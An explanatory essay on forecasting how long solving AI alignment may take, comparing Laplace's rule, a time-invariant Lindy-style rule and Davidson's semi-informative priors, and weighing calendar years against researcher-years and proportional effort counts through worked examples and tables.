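# Measuring progress on AI alignment by research effort instead of calendar years

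## What an elapsed-time prior is and what counts as a trial

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. A handful of people worked on it in the early 2000s, and thousands do now. They have not solved it, and companies keep building more capable systems, so it matters how long a solution is likely to take.

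An elapsed-time prior is a forecast of whether a problem will be solved, based only on how long, or how hard, people have tried without success. The forecaster treats the problem's history as a run of failed trials, where a trial is one unit of opportunity to solve it, and estimates how likely the next trial is to succeed. The forecast is a "prior" in the statistical sense, a starting estimate to revise after looking at the research itself.

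Such a forecast needs a defined event, and there is no agreed definition of solving alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers one in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). By his definition, people have solved the problem if they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw on those agents' main abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided a "loss of control", in which AI systems acting against human intentions end up as the dominant actors on the planet. A world could meet this definition and lose control of its AI soon afterwards, because the definition doesn't require safety to last, extend to still stronger systems, or survive competition with reckless developers.

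Others disagree about whether there is any point at which alignment would count as solved. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), judges that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* puts alignment in the same class as geopolitical stability, which nobody expects a single paper to settle. If that essay is right, there is no event to which an elapsed-time prior for alignment could apply. "Solved" will therefore mean only that alignment has an end point people would recognise on reaching it, and that they have reached it. Where the end point lies affects how hard the problem is, but not how the prior is calculated.

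### Laplace's rule of succession

The arithmetic goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he put the start of history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again.

The reasoning runs as follows. Each day is a trial with the same unknown chance *p* that the run of sunrises ends. Before any observations, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A run of *n* trials without the event has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so small values of *p* gain weight as the run gets longer. The average value of *p* after *n* such trials is

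∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession for an event that has never happened. For the sun, the event is a morning without a sunrise. For a research problem, it is the solution. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* trials gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance that the run of failures continues through all of them.

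Laplace cautioned that the probability of another sunrise is far higher for someone who understands why the sun rises. Similarly, someone who can see that a proof is nearly complete, or that a research approach has failed, should base their forecast on that knowledge rather than on the number of years elapsed.

The best-known application to research concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worked through it in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. With one trial per year, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the following year at 1/66, and the chance by 2036 at 20%.

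Unlike those figures, the rule's figures for the early years look absurd. With *n* = 0 the formula gives 1/2, so the scientists who founded the field at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year.

The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial, which nobody has a principled way to choose. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops from 91% to 83%. If it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. Both faults arise because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long it lasts. A forecaster who uses one-month trials therefore in effect assumes a much easier problem than one who uses one-year trials.

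### A rule that does not depend on the length of a trial

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI set out to remove the arbitrary choice of trial length. They give the example of estimating the chance of another decade without an earthquake in a region that has just gone ten years without one. A seismologist who treats the past decade as one trial gets 2/3, while one who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 11/21, or about 52%.

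The way out is to keep cutting. Divide each year into *k* trials, so that *T* years without success make *kT* failures and the next *t* years hold *kt* more trials. The chance that all of them fail is (*kT* + 1)/(*kT* + *kt* + 1). As *k* grows, the two stray 1s stop mattering and the expression settles at

*T*/(*T* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/*T*).

The answer depends only on the ratio of future time to past time, which is the same in years, months or seconds. For the earthquake region, the answer is exactly 1/2.

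If a problem has been open for 20 years, the chance that it stays open for another five is 1/(1 + 5/20), or 80%, so the chance of a solution in that time is 20%. The chance of a solution rises to 33% over ten years, 50% over 20, 75% over 60, and 90% over 180. The median wait is therefore 20 years, the same as the time already spent. If another 20 years pass without a solution, the median wait becomes 40 years.

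People call this pattern the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where, according to a 1964 article, people speculated about comedians' careers. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) traces it to Benoît Mandelbrot, who formulated it for the length of careers in 1982. Ord shows that the effect does not require the thing itself to change. Suppose a problem has some fixed chance of being solved each year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each further year of failure is evidence that the chance was small all along. The estimated hazard rate (the chance per year of a solution, given that none has come yet) therefore falls roughly as one divided by the age of the problem, for example from 5% a year after 20 years to 2.5% after 40.

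The pattern's record is mixed. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same median by another route, assuming that an observer turns up at a random moment in a thing's life. In 1993 he applied the method to the 44 plays then running on Broadway, and by 2016 42 of them had closed, all within the 95% range. The test was not demanding, because that range ran from one thirty-ninth of a play's current age to 39 times its age. Caves's critical assessment of the method, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), grants it "a grain of truth". Ord illustrates the pattern's weakness with human life. If someone guessed, in each year of every person's life, that the person would live exactly as long again as they already had, half the guesses would be too high and half too low. They would still be terrible guesses, giving two more years to a two-year-old and eighty to an eighty-year-old.

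For research, the more damaging problem is that the time-invariant rule is too optimistic early in a project. It gives a 50% chance of success in the next week after one week of work, and a 50% chance of success in the next year after one year. Dividing time finely removes the dependence on trial length but keeps the optimism of Laplace's rule. Sevilla and Erdil themselves warn that the rule works badly when people have good reason to expect a long wait and have not been trying for long.

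### Adding a judgement about difficulty

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster state how hard the problem looked before anyone began. The resulting "semi-informative" prior has four inputs.

- The **first-trial probability** is the chance of success assigned to the first trial before any failures. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of **virtual successes** sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial view. The name comes from reading Laplace's rule as if one success and one failure had already occurred before the first real trial. More virtual successes mean slower revision.
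- The **start time** is the date from which failures count as evidence. For AGI, Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The **trial definition** says what one trial is.

They combine in a single update rule:

E(*p*) = 1/(γ + *n*/α).

Here *p* is the unknown chance that any one trial succeeds, and E(*p*) is the forecaster's current estimate of it, which is also their probability that the next trial succeeds. γ (gamma) is one divided by the first-trial probability, so it is 300 when that probability is 1/300. *n* is the number of failed trials since the start time, and α (alpha) is the number of virtual successes. With γ = 2 and α = 1, the formula reduces to Laplace's 1/(*n* + 2).

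The denominator measures estimated difficulty. It is the sum of γ, the forecaster's initial estimate, and *n*/α, the amount added by the failures so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the role of α with a first-trial probability of 1/100 followed by 100 failures. With one virtual success (α = 1), the estimate halves to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson also tried a tenth of a virtual success, with which just 50 failures lower the estimate to 1/600. He rejected this as an overreaction, because 50 years of failure are not that surprising if the yearly chance was 1/100. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1, which is convenient because a first-trial probability of 1/*N* then gives an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials.

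For the problem that has been open for 20 years, with yearly trials and one virtual success, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Chance of a solution next year | Chance within 20 years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 4.5% | 49% | 21 years |
| Time-invariant | 4.8% | 50% | 20 years |
| Semi-informative, first-trial probability 1/100 | 0.8% | 14% | 119 years |
| Semi-informative, first-trial probability 1/300 | 0.3% | 6% | 319 years |

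In the bottom row, two decades of failure lower the estimate only from 1/300 to 1/320, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. The failures dominate the estimate only when *n*/α is much larger than γ. With one virtual success, the estimate then follows the Lindy pattern again.

The first-trial probability needs a defence, and the available ones are not strong. Davidson chose 1/300 as a central value for AGI, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, by looking at how often comparable things have happened. These included ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, and notable mathematical conjectures, which have been resolved at a rate of about one in 170 per year. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. They also concern AGI, so applying the numbers to alignment would take a further argument.

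There is at least a good reason not to return to a first-trial probability of 1/2, as in Laplace's rule. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that the problem has no solution, which is a real possibility for alignment if the "category mistake" essay is right. Laplace's rule gives a solvable problem such a high chance of early success that 20 years of failure raise the 20% to 84%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it rises only to 21%.

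### Rescaling the clock and bending it

The trial definition remains, and a change to it can do two quite different things.

Counting trials in months or days instead of years multiplies the number in every period by the same factor, so any two decades still contain equal numbers of trials. Davidson's rule still gives about the same forecast, provided that the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 for a year becomes 1/3,600 for a month. After 20 years, or 240 failed months, the probability of success in the next month is 1/(3,600 + 240). Over the next twelve months, that comes to about 1/320, the same as with yearly trials.

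Counting trials in researcher-years (the work of one researcher for one year) instead of calendar years gives more weight to periods with more researchers. If a 20-year-old field had ten researchers in its first decade and a hundred in its second, counting each calendar year as one trial gives ten trials per decade. Counting researcher-years gives 100 trials in the first decade and 1,000 in the second, so 91% of the trials took place in the second decade. Adjusting the first-trial probability can't undo this, because the proportion of trials in each decade has changed.

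The mathematics also allows researcher-years to be used instead of calendar years. Ord notes that the Lindy pattern can appear in quantities that have no connection with time. For example, someone who picks a random house on a street and finds that it is number *n* can take 2*n* as a median guess for how many houses the street has. Using researcher-years in the time-invariant rule changes the forecast for the imaginary field. Another year of work by a hundred people adds 5% to the calendar count but 9% to the researcher-years, so the chance of a solution in that year is 8.3% instead of 4.8%.

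Davidson considered how far back to start the clock for AGI. One could argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting every year since as an equal trial, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%. But a year in the Bronze Age, with few people and hardly any technical progress, offered less opportunity to develop AGI than a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted each year by world population, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 were equivalent to 168 modern years, and the chance rose to 2.9%.

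Alignment research is a few decades old, but its workforce has grown so fast that researchers now do far more work in a year than they did early on. Each researcher-year could count as one trial, or, as Davidson prefers for AGI, each 1% increase in the total research done so far. Which of these should count as an attempt at solving alignment, and how much does the choice affect the forecast?

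## How a prior measured in effort becomes a forecast in years

A forecast in researcher-years gives the chance of a solution by the time people have done a certain amount of further work. To turn this into a forecast in calendar years, the forecaster also has to predict how many people will work on the problem in each coming year.

### From researcher-years to dates

Suppose every researcher-year has the same small, unknown chance λ (lambda) of producing the solution. The chance that *N* researcher-years all fail is then e^(−λ*N*), so a long run of failures makes large values of λ less plausible. The forecaster also needs a prior, which is a view of how plausible each value of λ was before anyone started. Sevilla and Erdil argue that someone who knows nothing about a rate should hold a prior that stays the same when the units change, which means giving each λ a weight proportional to 1/λ.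 With no successes on record, this prior puts so much weight on rates near zero that the forecast is certain failure forever. They fix this by adding one imaginary success, which multiplies the weights by λ and cancels the 1/λ. They concede that this makes low rates artificially unlikely.

After *N* failures, each λ therefore has a weight proportional to e^(−λ*N*). Write *N*′ for the cumulative effort at some later point. The chance that the problem is still unsolved when effort reaches *N*′ is

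∫ e^(−λ*N*′) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λ*N*) dλ = (1/*N*′) ÷ (1/*N*) = *N*/*N*′,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. This is the time-invariant rule, *T*/(*T* + *t*), with researcher-years in place of years. Each doubling of cumulative effort halves the chance that the problem is still open.

Turning the prior into a forecast in years requires a projection of staffing. If cumulative effort grows from *N* today to *N*(*t*) in *t* years, the chance that the problem is still unsolved then is *N*/*N*(*t*).

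If a field has done *N* researcher-years of work so far and currently does *r* per year, the hazard rate is *r*/*N*. The inverse, *N*/*r*, is the effort-weighted age, which is the number of years today's staff would need to do as much work as the field has already done. A field with 100 people and 1,000 researcher-years of past work has an effort-weighted age of ten years and a hazard rate of 10% a year, whether it began 12 or 60 years ago.

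### Steady growth makes the hazard rate constant

If cumulative effort grows exponentially at rate *g*, then *N*(*t*) = *N*e^(*gt*), and the chance that the problem is still unsolved after *t* years is

*N* ÷ *N*e^(*gt*) = e^(−*gt*).

The amount of past work cancels out, leaving a constant hazard rate of *g*, the growth rate of cumulative effort. The median wait is therefore (ln 2)/*g*, the time cumulative effort takes to double, and the mean wait is 1/*g*.

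The effort-weighted age is also 1/*g*. Under steady growth, the field had *r*e^(−*gs*) researchers *s* years ago. Summing this over the whole past gives *r*/*g* researcher-years, and dividing by today's *r* gives 1/*g*. The sum assumes that growth stretches back indefinitely, but the effort-weighted age is only 3% lower for a field that began five doublings ago.

The hazard rate is constant even though the rule grows more pessimistic with every failure. The estimated chance that the next researcher-year succeeds falls as 1/*N*, but the number of researchers rises in proportion to *N*, so the two changes cancel. Ten more years of failure would leave the chance of success in the following year unchanged. An excited atom with a known decay rate behaves in the same way. As Caves puts it, the news that the atom has not yet decayed "simply resets the clock".

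Under the calendar count, the hazard rate after *t* more years is 1/(*T* + *t*), which keeps falling, and the mean wait is infinite. The mean is the area under the curve *T*/(*T* + *t*), which falls too slowly for that area to be finite. For a problem that has been open for 20 years, the first thousand years contribute 79 years to the mean and the first million contribute 216, and the total keeps growing without limit. The appendix of *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that expected remaining life can be proportional to age only if the probability density of lifetimes falls faster than one over the lifetime squared. Under the time-invariant rule, the density falls at exactly that rate, so the median remaining life is proportional to age, as in Lindy's law, but the mean is infinite.

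The required effort has an infinite mean in researcher-years too. Exponential growth in effort makes the mean finite in calendar years, because a problem that needs a thousand times all past work takes only about ten doublings of cumulative effort.

Real fields may fall between steady growth and no growth. Caves gives a formula for hazard rates that decline more slowly than 1/*T* and applies it to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. The chance that *Nature* lasts another 123 years is 50% if the hazard rate falls as 1/*T*, 13% if it stays at one in 60 per year, and about 30% in a case halfway between the two. For research, the halfway case would be a field whose cumulative effort grows by a smaller percentage each year.

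### An invented field under growth, freeze and decline

A hypothetical 20-year-old field has accumulated 800 researcher-years of work, and that total has doubled every four years. The growth rate *g* is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so the field now does 0.173 × 800, or about 139, researcher-years of work a year. Its effort-weighted age is 800/139, or about 5.8 years. If growth continues, the median wait is four years.

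If hiring stops today and the staff stays at 139, cumulative effort after *t* years is 800 + 139*t*, and the chance that the problem is still unsolved is 1/(1 + *t*/5.8). This is the calendar formula with the effort-weighted age in place of the actual age. The forecast is the same as for a field that began 5.8 years ago with its present staff, and the median wait is 5.8 years. From today, the hazard rate falls in the Lindy pattern.

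A decline in staffing changes the forecast more fundamentally, because it limits how much work people will ever do. If staffing shrinks at a continuous rate *d*, all future effort adds up to *r*/*d*. When the staff halves every four years, that total is another 800 researcher-years, and the chance of ever solving the problem is 50%. With a slower decline of 5% a year, the total is about 2,700 more researcher-years and the chance is 77%.

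| Assumption | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Ever | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort count, growth continues | 16% | 58% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 4.0 years |
| Effort count, staffing frozen | 15% | 46% | 63% | 78% | 100% | 5.8 years |
| Effort count, staff falls 5% a year | 14% | 43% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 6.8 years |
| Effort count, staff halves every 4 years | 14% | 37% | 45% | 49% | 50% | never reached |
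| Calendar count | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 100% | 20 years |

Staffing plans have little effect on the forecast for the next year, since all four effort forecasts start from the same 139 people. They matter much more over longer periods, with a solution becoming 90% likely after 13 years if growth continues and after 52 years if staffing is frozen. Even so, in this example the median shifts more with the choice between researcher-years and calendar years than with the choice between growth and a freeze.

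Some counting errors don't affect the effort forecasts. If a census misses half the researchers in every year, *N* and *r* are both half their true values, and the effort-weighted age is still correct. Overlooking early work is more serious. If the invented field had drawn on another 800 researcher-years of older, uncounted work, its effort-weighted age would double to 11.5 years, and the median wait would rise to 6.3 years with growth and 11.5 years with a freeze.

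The time-invariant rule makes these forecasts too optimistic as well, and a first-trial probability can correct this as it did for calendar years. If that probability is 1/γ per researcher-year, with one virtual success, the chance of remaining unsolved becomes very nearly (γ + *N*)/(γ + *N*′). The initial judgement of difficulty works like γ extra researcher-years of past failure. With γ at 8,000, an illustrative figure, the invented field's hazard rate starts at 1.6% a year and climbs towards 17% as actual researcher-years outgrow γ. The median wait is 14 years if growth continues and 63 if staffing freezes. The constant hazard rate and the small delay that a freeze adds to the median wait therefore both depend on having no prior reason to think the problem hard.

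### Ignorance about years and ignorance about effort

A prior over calendar years and a prior over research effort are both meant to express ignorance of how hard the problem is, but in the invented field their median waits differ by a factor of five. This is because a prior that is scale-free in time can't also be scale-free in effort when effort grows exponentially.

A scale-free prior depends only on ratios. Measured in calendar years, it gives a problem a 50% chance of being solved each time its age doubles, whether from 20 years to 40 or from 40 to 80. If the hypothetical field keeps growing, its cumulative effort rises 32-fold between years 20 and 40, and 1,024-fold between years 40 and 80. A prior that is scale-free in effort therefore gives a 97% chance of a solution in the first period and a 99.9% chance in the second.

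A scale-free prior gives the same forecast whether time is measured in years or months. Switching from years to researcher-years changes the forecast in a growing field, because each additional year multiplies effort by the same factor instead of adding a fixed amount. The two measures are proportional only when staffing is constant, and in that case the two forecasts agree.

Each prior looks strange when translated into the other's units. The effort prior becomes e^(−*gt*), which has a timescale of 5.8 years. The calendar prior implies enormous difficulty. If growth continued, its median wait of 20 years would bring total effort to 25,600 researcher-years, compared with 1,600 for the effort prior. Its 10% chance of a wait beyond 180 years would mean a 10% chance that the problem needs more than 28 quadrillion researcher-years. After about a century of such growth, the field would have to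 employ as many people as are now alive. Growth must stop long before then, so anyone who applies the calendar prior to a fast-growing field is making an assumption about when growth will end or how little the extra people contribute.

Caves argues that the 1/*T* rule suits only a forecaster who knows of no timescale associated with the thing in question, and that whether this holds "must be judged case by case". This gives a test for choosing between calendar years and researcher-years. A field that doubles every four years has an obvious timescale, as a human life does, provided that its staffing affects when the problem is solved. That counts against applying the rule to calendar years in such a field. Researcher-years could also have a natural scale, for instance if alignment closely resembled a past project of known size, but the growth of staffing doesn't supply one.

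### A random year or a random researcher-year

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) derives the same formula without a prior over rates. If an observer encounters something at a random moment in its lifetime, the fraction of that lifetime already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The future will be at least *Y* times as long as the past exactly when that fraction is at most 1/(1 + *Y*), which has probability 1/(1 + *Y*). Setting *Y* = *t*/*T* gives the time-invariant rule.

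The effort version numbers all the researcher-years that people will spend before the solution, and assumes that the current one is a random draw from the list. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, discusses a puzzle of this form from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town boards the first tram, sees that it is number 100, and wants to estimate how many trams there are, assuming they are numbered from 1 upwards. Jeffreys's answer is that the chance of there being at least *N* trams is 100/*N*, so there is an even chance of 200 or more. Replacing the tram with the current researcher-year gives the *N*/*N*′ formula.

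These assumptions are very different in a growing field. Suppose the invented problem is solved four years from now, when cumulative effort reaches 1,600 researcher-years. The last four years are then a sixth of the field's 24-year history but contain half of its researcher-years. The chance of being in those last four years is therefore one in six for someone placed in a random year and one in two for someone placed in a random researcher-year.

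Gott applied both clocks to the survival of the human species. Measured in time, a past of 200,000 years gives a 95% range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. But the human population has grown, so most people who have ever lived were born late in that history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Doomsday Argument* that the calculation therefore needs a "population clock" that advances by one unit with each birth. About 60 billion past births give a range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births. If the population held steady at 12 billion and people lived 80 years each, there would be 150 million births a year, and the range would be 10 to about 15,000 years. The median estimate of the time remaining would fall from 200,000 years to 400.

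Assuming a steady population here is like assuming a staffing freeze in research. Bostrom notes that faster growth would bring the end closer, while a drastic fall in population could spread the same number of births over millions of years. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses 117 billion past births and 132 million a year, which implies a median of about 890 years. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, gives 760 years as a standard answer. The difference from 400 years comes mostly from the estimate of past births, where an undercount is equivalent to overlooking early research.

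Gott's successful predictions don't help us choose between measuring progress in calendar years and in research effort. He predicted how much longer the 313 world leaders in office on the day his 1993 paper appeared would stay in power. By 2003, the outcome was settled for 312 of them, assuming nobody governs past the age of 100, and his 95% range had held for 94.55% of those. That is good calibration, and a better test than his predictions for 44 Broadway shows. But a country has one head of government however long that person stays, so the data include nothing like a workforce that doubles every few years.

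The random-year assumption suits an outsider whose interest in a problem does not depend on how many people work on it. Gott, for example, saw the Berlin Wall in 1969 because he happened to pass it on a European holiday. But most people who ask how long a research problem will take work on it, fund it or read about it, and there are more of them when the field is large. Someone who asks because they joined during a hiring boom is closer to a random draw from researcher-years. Gott refuses to use the formula at weddings, since guests are there because the marriage is beginning, and the same caution applies to people who entered a field because of a boom.

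Neither random draw is enough on its own to justify the forecast. Caves shows that the random-moment argument holds for someone who knows a thing is in progress but not how old it is. Once the observer knows its age, they are at an identifiable point in its history, and the only correct update is to take their prior and rule out total durations shorter than that age. The same applies to researcher-years, because they come in order: the 800th follows the 799th and isn't drawn at random. Bostrom objects that Gott ignores other evidence. For example, someone with explosives in a truck outside Stonehenge shouldn't forecast its future from its age.

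Whether to count calendar years or effort depends on what brings a solution about, and there is a strong argument for counting effort. If every researcher quit tomorrow, a 20-year-old problem would still have a 33% chance of being solved within ten years under the calendar count. After those ten idle years, the median wait would rise from 20 years to 30, although nobody had tried anything and failed. Under the effort count, the problem has no chance of being solved while nobody is working on it, and the idle years don't change the estimate of how much more effort it needs.

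Counting calendar years is easier to defend if the solution depends on something that extra researchers can't speed up. Experiments take time to run, one result may have to come before the next, and people can't study an AI system that nobody has built. If these delays limit progress, a hundredfold increase in staff adds few new opportunities to solve the problem, and a year is a reasonable unit. A forecaster who counts calendar years can also avoid predicting staffing, but only by assuming that it makes no difference.

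AI alignment has grown from a handful of researchers to thousands, so it is more plausible that the chance of success in a year rises with the number of researchers than that it stays the same. Effort is therefore a better starting point than calendar time, but the thousandth researcher-year may not offer as good a chance as the first.

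## Counting each researcher-year or each percentage increase

If later researcher-years count for less than early ones, a forecaster needs a rule for how quickly their value falls. Davidson compared three such rules for forecasting AGI.

- The absolute effort count treats every researcher-year as one trial, whenever it takes place. The thousandth is worth as much as the first.
- A within-year count treats each 1% increase in the number of people working in a given calendar year as one trial. A year with 100 researchers contains 463 trials, because it takes 463 successive increases of 1% to get from one person to 100. A year with 200 researchers contains only 70 more. Extra people therefore add less and less within a year, but each new year starts afresh.
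- The proportional effort count treats each 1% increase in cumulative effort as one trial. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years of total work provides 70 trials, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000.

In a field that grows exponentially, the number of trials per year grows exponentially under the absolute count, rises by a fixed amount each year under the within-year count, and stays constant under the proportional count. The table shows this for the invented 20-year-old field, whose total past work is 800 researcher-years and doubles every four years. All hazard rates in the table follow the time-invariant rule, so each is the current number of trials per year divided by all trials so far.

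| One trial is | Trials per year now | Trials per year in ten years | Hazard rate now | Hazard rate in ten years | Median wait if growth continues | Median wait if staffing freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher-year | 139 | 784 | 17% | 17% | 4 years | 5.8 years |
| 1% more researchers within a year | 496 | 670 | 7.7% | 5.5% | 11 years | 13 years |
| 1% more cumulative effort | 17 | 17 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 20 years | 179 years |
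| A calendar year | 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 20 years | 20 years |

The within-year count is hard to recommend because it depends on what counts as one unit of staff. If a census counted teams of five instead of individuals, every year would lose 162 trials, and a year with fewer than five researchers would have a negative number of trials. Davidson thinks this count gives plausible-looking results but has less theory behind it. The serious choice is between the absolute and proportional counts.

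### Why the proportional count gives back the calendar forecast

If effort grows at a steady rate, each year adds the same percentage to cumulative effort and so contains the same number of 1% increases. The invented field has had about 17 of these increases every year. Treating each increase as a trial, instead of each year, is like measuring time in three-week periods instead of years. It doesn't change the forecast, so the median wait is still 20 years.

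In a steadily growing field, two forecasters who both measure research effort can therefore disagree by a factor of five if one counts each researcher-year equally and the other counts each percentage increase equally. The second forecaster will agree exactly with someone who counts only calendar years. The choice between these two ways of counting effort thus matters more than the choice between effort and calendar years.

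The two effort counts imply very different views of how hard the problem might be. Under the absolute count, the chance that the problem is still open halves each time cumulative effort doubles, whereas under the proportional count it halves each time the *number of doublings* doubles. The invented field began with 25 researcher-years of earlier work and has gone through five doublings to reach 800, so the proportional count gives it an even chance of needing more than five further doublings, or more than 25,600 researcher-years in total. A forecaster who switches from calendar years to proportional effort therefore still predicts the same enormous amounts of effort as the calendar prior.

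The proportional and calendar counts match under steady growth but differ once growth changes. If staffing freezes at 139 people, those five doublings take 179 years. If staffing instead starts to double every two years, the median wait falls from 20 years to 12. Of the four counts, the proportional count is the most sensitive to a hiring freeze.

Counting percentage increases also requires an estimate of the work done before the count begins. In a field that began from nothing, the first researcher-year would be an infinite percentage increase. Davidson avoids this by assuming that people had done a little relevant research before 1956 and that the total was already growing steadily. The result depends on the size of this initial stock, which nobody can measure well in a young field. If the invented field had started with one researcher-year instead of 25, it would have gone through 9.6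 doublings to reach 800, and the median wait with continued growth would be 39 years instead of 20.

### Deriving the proportional count from a model of research

Davidson's main argument for the proportional count starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*^φ.

*A* is the level of technology in the field, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. *L* is the number of researchers. δ (delta) is a positive constant that converts their work into progress. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects research today. If φ is zero, a researcher adds the same amount to *A* however much people already know. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, for example by giving them better tools. If it is negative, earlier discoveries make further progress harder, perhaps because people find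 the easy ideas first.

The argument requires φ to be below 1. If φ were 1, dividing both sides by *A* would give a percentage growth rate of technology of δ*L*, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. Jones took this as evidence that φ is below 1.

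The next step is to collect the technology terms on one side:

*A*^(−φ) d*A* = δ*L* d*t*.

Adding up the right-hand side over the whole past gives δ*N*, where *N* is cumulative effort. Adding up the left-hand side gives *A*^(1−φ)/(1 − φ), provided that φ is below 1 and that technology started from a negligible level. Solving for *A* gives

*A* = *kN*^*m*, with *m* = 1/(1 − φ) and *k* = [(1 − φ)δ]^*m*.

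Each 1% increase in cumulative effort therefore raises technology, *A*, by a fixed percentage, whether the field has done 100 researcher-years of work or 100,000. If φ is 0.5, *m* is 2, and 1% more research raises *A* by 2.01%. If φ is −1, *m* is 0.5, and 1% more research raises *A* by about 0.5%.

Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in cumulative effort is also as likely as any other to produce it. A forecaster doesn't need to know φ or δ to use this result. They affect the size of the chance, but the forecaster sets that separately through the first-trial probability.

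This result depends heavily on the assumption that equal percentage increases in *A* have equal chances of success. If equal *absolute* gains in *A* have equal chances instead, the value of a researcher-year depends on φ. When φ is zero, *A* is proportional to *N*, and the result is the absolute count. When φ is 0.5, later researcher-years are worth more than early ones, so the thousandth counts ten times as much as the hundredth. The Jones model alone therefore doesn't establish that the value of a researcher-year falls.

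Davidson concedes that the assumption is "not a trivial claim" and gives two reasons for it, which are reasonable judgements about AGI rather than measurements. First, if absolute gains were what mattered, impressive breakthroughs would become more frequent with each successive 1% improvement in technology, and this does not seem to happen. Second, his uncertainty about how much progress AGI requires spans many orders of magnitude, and giving each percentage increase an equal chance expresses that kind of uncertainty.

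The argument is weaker for alignment. Economists can estimate φ for an industry by comparing its research effort with a measure of its output, such as productivity. Alignment has no comparable measure of how much people know, so nobody can check whether that knowledge rises by a constant percentage as the field grows. The better count may depend on what a solution would look like. If it is one idea that any competent researcher might have, each researcher-year is another chance to find it, and the absolute count fits. The proportional count fits better if a solution requires raising the general level of understanding by an unknown number of orders of magnitude.

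The invented field did 25 researcher-years of work in its first four years and 400 in its last four, but the proportional count treats the two periods as equally good opportunities to solve the problem. That is believable if the first researchers could work on the easy ideas, but less believable if they lacked something essential. Alignment researchers in the early 2000s had no highly capable AI systems to experiment on.

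### A million years of failure

Davidson considers the absolute count unreasonable after very long periods of failure. If research effort grows exponentially, the hazard rate it implies settles at the growth rate and stays there. After a thousand or even a million years without AGI, a forecaster using this count would be just as confident as before that AGI would arrive the following year.

The result sounds absurd mostly because of the growth involved. If a field grows by 11% a year for a thousand years, its yearly effort rises by a factor of about 10^45, just enough to offset the forecaster's loss of confidence in each researcher-year.

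No field can grow like that for long. Davidson calculates that if 22,000 AI researchers increased by 12.9% a year for 80 years, there would be about 360 million of them, or 5% of today's world population.

If growth stops, the absolute count no longer behaves this way. A field that has grown at 11% a year has an effort-weighted age of roughly ten years. If its staffing then stays constant and it keeps failing, the hazard rate falls to about 0.1% a year after a thousand years, and to about one in a million after a million years. The million-year example therefore goes wrong by assuming endless exponential growth, not by counting each researcher-year equally.

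The proportional count has the opposite problem, because trials become rarer over time. With a constant workforce, each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as long as the one before. Davidson worked out a case in which the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays level. The chance that AGI takes more than 150 years of research is 67%, and the chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years is 41%. So if the first 150 years fail, more than a million further years of work by a very large workforce have only about a 39% chance of success. He presents this long tail as convenient for readers who think his calendar count gives very late dates too little probability. It could also represent the possibility that the problem has no solution. But anyone who finds the absolute count too optimistic over such long periods should find the proportional count too pessimistic.

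Davidson has another objection, which doesn't depend on endless growth. When the first-trial probability is low, counting each researcher-year gives the early years almost no chance of success and then concentrates the probability in a few decades. He sees no good reason to think AGI is much more likely after about 50 years of research than after 30 or 70.

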